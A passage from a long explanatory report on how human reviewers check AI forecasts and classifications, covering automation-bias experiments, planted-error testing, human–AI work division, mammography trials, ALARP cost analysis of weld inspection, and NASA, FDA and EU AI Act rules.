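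Most tests of reviewers don't reproduce these conditions. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how a high rate of cancer affects radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Half of their mammograms came from women with the disease, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. Researchers use so many positive cases because they would otherwise need thousands of images to see any errors at all, but as a result, reviewers may perform better in a test than at work.

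### Reviewers who never learn the answer

The experiments on wrong advice also contain far more machine errors than a well-tested forecasting system should produce. The doctors received faulty advice in three cases out of six, and every mark that the teachers saw was wrong. Most of the tasks took minutes or hours. Using these results to predict how an engineer will behave after two years of approving sound risk estimates is extrapolation. The engineer might defer more than the participants did, because he or she has seen so few errors, or less, because a mistake could kill someone.

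A bigger gap is that researchers can measure deference only when they know the right answer, such as which mammograms showed cancer or what mark a student deserved. A reviewer who approves too low a risk estimate for a dam will probably never see the dam fail. If the reviewer rejects a sound estimate and the owner strengthens the dam, nobody will discover that the work was unnecessary. But the owner will immediately complain about the delay and expense of a rejection, which may push reviewers towards approval.

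*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that most had not told participants how their decisions turned out. Studies that did tended to report better results from people and AI together. This evidence is tentative because those studies may have differed in other ways. But if people learn from feedback when to overrule a machine, reviewers of rare hazards have little opportunity to learn it because, like the participants in most of these experiments, they seldom find out how their decisions turned out.

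The definition of automation bias is also hard to apply to forecasts. Skitka's students made an error of commission when they followed the aid even though a gauge that was always right contradicted it. No such gauge exists for the probability of a dam failure. If a reviewer accepts an AI's figure, an auditor can't tell whether the reviewer deferred or reached the same view independently, unless the reviewer wrote down an estimate before seeing the AI's.

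The experiments are therefore most relevant to the parts of a hazard forecast that have right answers, such as whether the units match, whether a cited test supports the claim, and whether the conditions are within the model's tested range. Reviewers can overlook errors in these just as radiologists can overlook a visible tumour. There is almost no direct evidence on how often reviewers wrongly defer to the forecast's final probability.

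## What helps reviewers catch a machine's errors?

Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch a machine's errors. Some make reviewers think before they see its answer, and others try to make them more careful or better informed. A different approach is to give people only the cases where they are likely to help.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A cognitive forcing function makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary version, participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In the three forcing versions, they either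 decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped participants when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have made participants slightly worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that they chose correctly on about 67% of those meals instead of 72%. That loss is worth accepting if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as in most safety reviews.

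Participants found the forcing versions more complex. They also did worse when a system was wrong the more they trusted and liked it. If an organisation lets its reviewers choose the interface they like best, they may therefore pick the least safe one.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment with less encouraging results. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 participants' psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The failure was clearest among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

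In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and rate the probability of a defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. One group made a first judgement before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other saw the assessment first. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of the other group. After those who judged first saw the AI's assessment, only 43% gave the right final answer, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

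Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose "medium". The wrong advice seems to have made them unsure more often than it convinced them. In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, judging first again did not improve the final answers.

The first judgement is therefore most useful if the organisation keeps it. If an engineer writes down a 5% risk for a dam before seeing the AI's figure of 0.1%, somebody else can investigate the disagreement even if the engineer then accepts the AI's figure. Agudo and colleagues similarly recommend that an outside auditor or committee examine such disagreements.

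### Do explanations help?

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised people's trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike. Links to sources instead encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out independently. For a forecast about a dam, a list of the inputs with a link to the measurement behind each one makes checking easier, while a fluent paragraph on why the dam is safe does not.

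AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more favourable result with heatmaps, which show the areas of an image that influenced the AI. Six radiologists each read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Without heatmaps, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before reading the image and 34% when they saw it afterwards, so reading the image first hardly protected them. Adding heatmaps cut both figures by about half.

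Heatmaps may help less with real errors. The researchers altered the rating but not the model, so the heatmap could still point to the evidence for the original rating. If the model itself makes a mistake, its heatmap may be as misleading as its rating. The heatmaps also came in the last of three phases, after the radiologists had practised with the AI.

### Training, warnings and accountability

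Short training may teach people to distrust a machine in general without helping them recognise its errors. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave randomly chosen school students a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it. These students and a control group then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Students adopted 52% of the wrong ones. The text did not significantly reduce this share, and it led students to ignore more of the correct advice, according to a University of Warwick summary. By contrast, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy intervention improved how students used a language model in a science task.

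Warning reviewers that an AI can be wrong may do little to help them catch its errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of dark and light cells with an AI that was wrong about one type of image. On those images, participants who had been warned made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had not and 4% for people working without AI. The warning helped more when participants later did the task alone. Those who had received it repeated the AI's mistake 15% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau urged people to distrust an AI whose advice was getting worse. Their research centre, TRR 318, reports that this did not improve performance and tended to harm it.

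The evidence on accountability is also mixed. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability made no significant difference, though pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often. Professionals may feel responsible without being told, so a formal rule may add less for them.

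Paying people for accuracy has had modest effects at best. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with an AI that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People without the AI answered 27% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9%. Paying the people with the AI for accuracy raised their score to 16%, which recovered less than half of the loss.

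### Checking an AI's figures on company emissions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest experiments on how to organise a review. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure to accept or flag as wrong. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

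Some participants also had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error. They flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. Despite the similar accuracy, the requirement is probably harmful in a safety review, because a missed error usually does more harm than an unnecessary question.

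Many organisations make reviewers justify a rejection but not an approval, so rejecting takes more work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging an error doesn't create extra work for the reviewer.

A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. However, it was worth only 7.5p to an average participant, on top of a £1.95 fee, so this is weak evidence about what a large bonus would do. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong.

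Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with less favourable views of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Peters and Scharlau's experiment suggests that an organisation can't improve its reviewers by making them sceptical, but it can include people who are already sceptical and avoid relying only on the enthusiasts who chose the system.

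The kind of error mattered even more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they could find only by understanding the reporting rules. The participants were members of the public, and specialists would probably catch more of the errors that depend on the rules. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so we can't tell from it how much harm the suggestions did.

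### Planting known errors

Airports face an extreme version of the reviewer's problem, because almost no bags contain a bomb. Many use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener that the image was a test. The practice gives screeners something to find and lets the airport measure how often they find it.

There is some experimental support for planting known errors in the material people review. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that after short bursts of searching with feedback, in which targets were common, people missed fewer targets when they became rare again. There is little direct evidence on whether planted errors help people review AI-written risk analyses, but Beck and colleagues suggest placing manipulated items throughout a task to see whether reviewers notice them.

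The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught more than four-fifths of the swapped digits but missed most of the errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot, so a test with only swapped digits would have overstated their ability to catch errors. For a hazard analysis, a tester could delete a known cause of failure, treat two linked pumps as independent, or cite a test that used different conditions. Somebody other than the reviewer must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone acts on the analysis.

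### Dividing the work

Reviewers can give more attention to difficult cases if they don't have to check the easy ones. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out how to choose which cases to automate and tested the method on fact-checking (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, revised August 2026).

The AI gives a probability x that a statement is true. If its probabilities are well calibrated, an automatic decision will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees the AI's figure gives the right answer. Automation is better when

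max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

For example, if the AI gives its answer a 95% chance of being right, and people who see that figure are right only 90% of the time, asking them to review it makes the result worse. If it gives its answer a 55% chance, a person who can look things up will probably do better than the AI alone.

The researchers measured V(x) by having each participant assess 30 statements. They used the results to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work between people and the AI, then tested all five on further statements. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best method automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's probability. Hiding the probability in those cases made no detectable difference, so the benefit came mainly from having people and the AI handle different cases. When people had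 to decide every case, they did better with the AI's probability than without it, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well as the exact figure.

Participants followed the AI too little, mostly because they were overconfident in what they had found themselves. This result differs from those of experiments on automation bias, perhaps because participants here learned the right answer after every statement.

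The experiment used GPT-4o. When Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of cases still gave some to people, but far fewer, and was barely more accurate than full automation. An organisation should therefore recalculate the division whenever it changes its model.

For safety forecasts, the rule needs a further change because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. An AI that gives a dam a 1% chance of failing is 99% sure it won't fail, so the rule could classify the dam as safe without human review. Yet 1% may be far above the risk at which the owner should act. The method can accommodate other goals, so an organisation could send people the cases near its threshold for action instead of those near 50%. It would still need many known outcomes to calibrate the AI and measure V(x), and it won't have those for rare disasters.

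### A division of work tested on patients

A Swedish breast screening trial offers better evidence, because researchers followed what happened to the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

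| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported method also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

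Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are an important check because a method can find more cancers by detecting small tumours that would never have caused harm. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, but it ruled out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as the limit.

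The trial tested the whole workflow, so it can't separate the benefit of how readings were allocated from the benefit of the AI's help with detection. It also doesn't show how often radiologists missed a cancer because the AI had given it a low score. That risk depends on the software version. In Norwegian data, the version used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to fewer than half of the interval cancers.

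*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's results. The AI acted as a third reader, and if its risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. The AI couldn't bias the first two readings, but the hospital saved no reading time.

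### When do human changes improve a forecast?

A reviewer can also change a forecast instead of just accepting or rejecting it. In official hurricane forecasts, experts don't always improve on the best model. Businesses have much more data on whether such changes help, because their managers routinely adjust computer sales forecasts.

In 2009, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Managers' large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. This is probably because managers made large changes when they knew something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when they were tinkering. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which suggests that managers were too optimistic about sales.

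Later studies were less favourable to the managers. Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee found in 2010 that experts' adjusted forecasts of drug sales were at best as good as the model's and more often worse. In 2022, Naghmeh Khosrowabadi, Kai Hoberg and Christina Imdahl studied adjustments to AI forecasts at a large retailer and found that, on average, the adjustments did not improve the forecasts. Large upward changes were common but often wrong, while large downward changes were rarer and usually more accurate.

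These findings suggest asking reviewers what information they have that the model lacks. An engineer who has just seen a crack in a dam has a good reason to raise the AI's risk estimate, but one who only feels that 2% is too high doesn't have a good reason to lower it. Organisations should also demand stronger evidence for changes that lower the estimated risk, because a plant's operator hopes for a low risk, just as the managers hoped for high sales.

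### How can an organisation measure its own reviewers?

How often reviewers overrule a machine is, by itself, weak evidence of how well they catch its errors. Agudo and colleagues cite RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't establish that officials defer too much, because the 3.2% covers every rating, and many of the lower-risk ratings may be right. The procedure may also discourage disagreement, because a second person has to approve any change.

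Organisations can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, their catch rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%. If they also find 12 genuine errors, there were probably about 15 in total, so they missed about three. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. With only ten planted errors, catching eight would give an interval of 49% to 94%, so most organisations will need to combine results over months or across several reviewers. They should also count how often reviewers reject correct items, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every planted error.

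To find out whether overrides improved the forecasts, an organisation has to save the machine's forecast, the reviewer's first estimate and the final figure, then score them against the outcomes. Suppose reviewers raise the AI's estimate from 10% to 30% in 50 cases. If the event happens in 12 of them, the AI's Brier score is 0.202 and the reviewers' is 0.186 (lower is better), so the changes helped. If it happens in only seven, the scores are 0.122 and 0.146, so the changes made the forecasts worse.

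This method doesn't work for overrides that lead to precautions, such as dam repairs. In those cases, the organisation can ask experts to judge the reasons the reviewer recorded at the time, without telling them which figure came from the AI.

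## How much checking is enough before a forecast is used?

No amount of testing makes a forecast certain, so an organisation eventually has to stop testing and decide. Deciding too early can leave people relying on a poor model, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model. But waiting can also do harm, because the method already in use makes mistakes. At the detection rates in the Swedish breast screening trial, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year will find about 140 fewer cancers at screening if it delays the AI-supported method by a year.

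### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Under this test, an employer would normally still have to build a barrier that costs £12,000 and prevents £10,000 of expected harm. Regulators also treat some risks as intolerable, however much it would cost to reduce them.

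Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, apply the rule to complex models, including AI. Three of the five researchers are affiliated with the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the rule in British workplaces. They define model risk much as the banks do. To calculate it, they take each possible situation and each output the model could give in it, multiply

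P(situation) × P(output in that situation) × cost of acting on the output,

and add up the results. They calculate the same total for the method already in use and choose whichever is lower. A model that nobody acts on has no risk beyond the money spent on developing it.

### An AI that reads X-rays of welds

Their example is weld inspection. Welds hold together pipelines, tanks and pressure vessels. An X-ray image, or radiograph, can reveal cracking, porosity (trapped gas bubbles) or lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not fill the full depth of the joint. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise sound welds and these three defects, then tested it on 246 images.

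They compared three inspection methods. In manual inspection, a person reads every image. In automated inspection, the company repairs whatever the network flags. In hybrid inspection, a person checks the images in which the network flags cracking or lack of penetration, the two more serious defects. The table combines the test results with the expected cost per image of inspection, repairs and failures.

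| True state of the weld | Test images | Classified correctly | Defects called sound | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 77 | 72 | – | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | 64 | 62 | 2 | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | 45 | 37 | 7 | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 60 | 0 | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The network missed 2 of the 64 cracks, or 3%, and none of the 60 images showing lack of penetration. As the rule of three shows, zero misses in 60 images does not prove that the error rate is zero, so Di Francesco and colleagues started with a prior that treats all possible error rates as equally likely and updated it with the test results. In effect, this adds one imaginary image to each of the network's four possible answers. The average estimate becomes (2 + 1)/(64 + 4), or 4.4%, for missing a crack and (0 + 1)/(60 + 4), or 1.6%,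 for missing a lack of penetration.

The costs are illustrative. An inspector costs £350 per image, and a repair costs between £500 and £3,000. For an unrepaired lack of penetration, the researchers assume a three-quarters chance of a leak costing about £50,000 and a one-quarter chance of a rupture averaging £240,000, which gives an average of £97,500. They assume half that cost for an unrepaired crack and a tenth for unrepaired porosity. Missed cracks therefore add 4.4% of £48,750, or about £2,150, to the automated cost of a cracked weld.

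Hybrid inspection is cheapest for sound welds and manual inspection is cheapest for defective ones. Nobody knows in advance which welds are defective, so the choice depends on how common defects are. If 90% of welds are sound and the rest are cracked, hybrid inspection costs an average of 0.9 × £43.82 + 0.1 × £3,440.96, or about £384 per image.

| Sound welds (the rest cracked) | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
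|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | £450 | £399 | £384 |
| 80% | £550 | £705 | £723 |

Hybrid inspection is cheaper than manual inspection when more than 87.2% of welds are sound. That threshold falls to 82.4% if all the defects are porosity, and to about 84.5% if the three kinds are equally common. Whether a company should adopt the network could therefore depend on how careful its welders are.

Hybrid inspection misses just as many cracks here as full automation, because nobody looks at the images that the network classifies as sound. Both methods would leave about four out of 100 cracked welds in service. The inspector mainly prevents unnecessary repairs. For the inspector to catch missed cracks, a company would also have to send them some of the images that the network had cleared.

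The result is also sensitive to the cost of a failure. If failures cost ten times as much, which they easily could if a rupture might kill someone, hybrid inspection would be better than manual inspection only if more than about 98.6% of welds were sound.

The 4.4% allows for the small number of test images, but not for a change in conditions. The training and test images came from the same research dataset, so the test does not show how well the network would read images from another company's equipment. The researchers also looked for signs that the network relied on the defects themselves, but in only one radiograph. They altered it until the network changed its answer from lack of penetration to sound, and found changes where the image showed missing metal, which is encouraging.

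### What if the inspectors make mistakes too?

The calculation assumes that human inspectors never make a mistake. Di Francesco and colleagues call this unrealistic, and say they chose it to give the network the hardest possible comparison. The assumption makes full automation look worse than it would against real inspectors, but it makes hybrid inspection look better than it is, because hybrid inspection relies on the same perfect inspector.

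*Human Reliability Assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT* (2023) describes how inspectors at a French nuclear plant missed a flaw in a weld on a pipe about three inches wide. Between 2012 and 2015, the plant had the weld radiographed three times, and five qualified people made six readings of the images. None recorded a crack-like flaw. In 2016, 13 months after the last inspection, the weld leaked steam. Specialists then re-examined the old radiographs and found a mark 70 mm long, roughly a quarter of the way round the pipe.

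The specialists knew that the weld had leaked, so the mark was easier for them to find. One case can't show how often inspectors miss flaws, but it shows that qualified people can miss the same flaw in several readings.

Even a low rate of human error would change the ranking of the three methods. Suppose inspectors' only mistake is missing some cracks, and they are equally likely to miss a crack whether or not the network has flagged it. If 90% of welds are sound, full automation becomes cheaper than hybrid inspection once inspectors miss more than about one crack in 300. If 80% are sound, full automation becomes cheaper than manual inspection once they miss more than about one in 60.

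The company needs to test its inspectors as well as its network before deciding whether to automate, because the inspectors' real error rate is unknown and the network's is uncertain. It could test the inspectors by mixing images of known defects into their ordinary work, like the planted errors described in the previous section.

### When is more testing worth the cost?

More testing is useful only if the results could change what somebody does. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) makes this point about equipment for finding flaws in structures, and it applies equally to tests of a forecast. The value of information is

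lowest expected cost if you choose now − expected cost if you see the results before choosing.

Di Francesco and colleagues compared the costs of manual and automated inspection for welds that lack penetration. On current evidence, manual inspection is cheaper, at £3,350 per image compared with £4,502 for automation. But £1,523 of the automated cost comes from an estimated 1.6% chance of a miss, and the network had no misses in its 60 test results. Automation would be cheaper if the true miss rate were below about 0.36%. Given the prior and those 60 results, the chance that the rate is that low is roughly one in five.

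For 100 radiographs of such welds, the researchers found that learning the network's true reliability would be worth £5,107. Further testing could be worth no more than this, because no real test removes all the uncertainty. A realistic test could still justify choosing the network, because its expected cost would fall just below the inspectors' if it classified another 211 of these images without a mistake.

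Testing the network on more sound welds would have no value by this measure, because hybrid inspection would still be the cheapest choice for those welds. The researchers conclude that an organisation should test where the results are most likely to improve a decision, which may not be where the model is most uncertain.

A mixed batch, such as the one in which 90% of welds are sound and the rest are cracked, is more realistic than a batch of 100 welds that are all known to lack penetration. For the mixed batch, hybrid inspection beats manual inspection only if the network misses fewer than about 5.8% of cracks. Its estimated miss rate is 4.4%, but there is about a one in four chance that the true rate is above 5.8%. At the researchers' average costs, knowing the true rate would be worth about £24 per image, or £24,000 to a company with 1,000 images to read. A company with 50 images should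 spend much less on testing the same network.

Waiting for the results also costs money. If the company keeps using manual inspection during the test, it expects to pay about £66 more per image than with hybrid inspection. After 360 images, the delay will have cost as much as the £24,000 that perfect information was worth. The company can avoid most of this cost by using hybrid inspection provisionally during the test, if a mistake in the meantime would be tolerable.

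Di Francesco and colleagues treat model risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. This is more lenient than the legal rule, which requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. A cautious company would therefore start asking at £5,107 whether more testing is disproportionate, and might well spend more.

The method is also much less useful for rare disasters. A year of extra records adds almost nothing to what a dam's owner knows about a 1 in 10,000 risk, so the calculation will give those records almost no value. The owner should then spend the money on something other than testing, such as a larger spillway, or make the decision without relying on the forecast, because the low value of more testing doesn't make the forecast safe to use.

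### How do official rules set the amount of evidence?

Most organisations can't quantify the consequences of every error, so official schemes usually sort models into broad risk classes. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew partly out of the Columbia inquiry, classifies a model by how much harm a wrong decision could do, from negligible to catastrophic, and by how much the model influences that decision. Each is rated on a five-step scale. Influence is "controlling" if the model is the only source of information, and negligible if ample test data from the real system are available.

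A model is a clear candidate for the full standard if it has controlling influence over a decision and the possible harm is moderate or worse. If its influence is negligible, managers can choose how much of the standard to apply, even when the harm could be catastrophic. An AI forecast of whether an unusual dam will fail would probably be in the strictest class, because failure could kill people and there may be little other evidence.

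Under NASA's definition of influence, a separate measurement of the dam would reduce the model's influence, but approval from an engineer who only read the AI's output would not. This is an advantage over asking only whether a person makes the final decision. By that test, a company could claim that its AI has little influence because an engineer approves every forecast, even though the engineer may just defer to the AI.

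NASA then grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on eleven factors, including the quality of the data, the validation and the handling of uncertainty. For validation, the levels are:

| Level | Evidence from validation |
|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs agree with data from the real system, over its full range and in its real environment |
| 3 | All key outputs agree with data from the real system in a representative environment |
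| 2 | Key outputs agree with data from a sufficiently similar system |
| 1 | The model's concept suits the problem and agrees with the available information |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

NASA advises against combining the grades, so excellent paperwork can't make up for poor validation. The standard leaves each project to set its own minimum grades, and the project has to report any shortfall to the decision-maker. A forecast of a disaster that has never happened can't reach level 4. The grades make that weakness visible, but the decision-maker still has to judge whether level 1 or 2 is good enough.

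The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a similar standard, V&V 40, in 2018 for computer models of medical devices, such as a simulation of whether an implant will crack. It adapts several ideas from NASA's standard, according to NASA's handbook. Developers first state the question they want to answer and the model's "context of use", meaning its exact role in answering it. They then assess the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. V&V 40 also leaves developers to set goals for the evidence that match this assessment.

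The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed much the same approach for AI that supports decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) lists seven steps: define the question, define the context of use, assess the risk, plan how to establish the model's credibility, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate.

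In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use AI to predict which trial participants are at low risk and can go home after a dose instead of being monitored in hospital. The model's influence is high because it alone determines who goes home, and the consequences of a mistake are serious because someone could have the reaction far from help. If the evidence supporting the model is too weak, the company may not have to abandon the model. It can add other evidence so that less depends on the AI, test more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model, or narrow its use.

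The framework was still a draft when *The FDA* (Davies, 2026) described it in February 2026. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. Companies can use the draft as a guide to what the FDA is likely to ask, but even final FDA guidance of this kind normally isn't binding.

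### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The uses it lists as high-risk include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and systems that triage emergency patients. AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, also counts as high-risk. A hurricane forecast doesn't clearly fit either group, although thousands of lives may depend on it.

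The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data, keep technical records, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and have a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The European Commission was going to issue a compulsory template for that plan, but now only has to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

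Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

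However, the earlier experiments on warnings and short training suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak protection against it. A hospital could give every doctor a leaflet about the bias and still have doctors who approve most of the AI's mistakes. The hospital would get much better evidence that oversight works by planting errors and measuring how many the doctors catch, but Article 14 doesn't require this.

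The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

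If a system is already on the market when these duties take effect for it, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private company could therefore buy a forecasting system in 2027 and use it for years without the duties applying. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements to old systems.

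The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems meant only to improve efficiency, performance or convenience. This seems to leave a gap for forecasts, because a provider could sell a model that predicts pump failures as a way to save on maintenance, and a water company could then rely on it to decide which pumps are safe to run.

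| Scheme | What determines the evidence needed | Minimum accuracy | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's standard | Possible harm and the model's influence | Set by each project | Compulsory only when a NASA directive cites it |
| V&V 40 | Possible harm and the model's influence | Set by the user | Voluntary |
| FDA framework | Possible harm and the model's influence | Judged case by case | Draft, non-binding |
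| EU AI Act | Whether the use is listed, with some exemptions for systems that don't materially influence decisions | "Appropriate" | Binding from the dates above |

None of the four gives a number for how much evidence is enough, which is reasonable because one number couldn't suit both a weld and a spacecraft. But this leaves the hardest judgement to the organisation that wants to use the model, so it should have to write that judgement down.

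### What should an approval record?

The table lists five things an approval should contain, using a sepsis alert as the example. The figures come from Michigan's results with Epic's second model.

| Item | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use and range | Prompts a nurse to review adult patients at this hospital when the score reaches 14; never used to rule out sepsis | Strong evidence that performance varies with place, patients and conditions |
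| Known failures | Misses 40% of the cases it can score, and 58% if cases that begin before a usable score also count | Strong evidence that such failures exist, but little that telling reviewers about them helps |
| Monitoring triggers | The hospital investigates if 16 or fewer of 200 flagged patients have sepsis, or if the vendor updates the model | Evidence that performance changes, but the choice of trigger is mostly practice |
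| Fallback | Nurses return to a stated manual check if the alerts stop or the hospital suspends them | Mostly practice and a few accidents |
| Person who can refuse | A named senior doctor who did not choose or build the model | Accident inquiries and studies of banks' incentives, but no direct experiment |

The permitted use has to be specific enough for someone to notice when a case falls outside it. Software can often check this, for example by comparing each input with the range in the validation data. If somebody uses a model outside its permitted uses or validated range, NASA's standard requires a warning on the results that states which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the results. Under that rule, the Columbia analysis would have had to state prominently that the foam was 400 times larger than the test pieces.

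The list of known failures should trigger extra checks, because warnings alone have little effect. If a model forecasts record heat poorly, a weather service can automatically send those forecasts to a specialist or compare them with a physics-based model. NASA also requires a log of every known defect until it is resolved, and a warning about unresolved defects whenever a decision-maker receives a model's results.

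A monitoring trigger needs a threshold chosen before the results come in. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, which is equivalent to 26 out of 200. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever 16 or fewer of 200 flagged patients have sepsis. This would happen by chance only about one time in 50 if nothing had changed, but about five times in six if the true share had halved. The trigger would therefore catch a large decline quickly without causing many needless investigations. It doesn't cover patients the model failed to flag, so the hospital also has to check a sample of those. Some changes, such as a new version of the model or a new laboratory test, should prompt an investigation without waiting for outcomes. NASA's standard similarly calls for "obsolescence criteria", which are changes in the real system that would make the model invalid.

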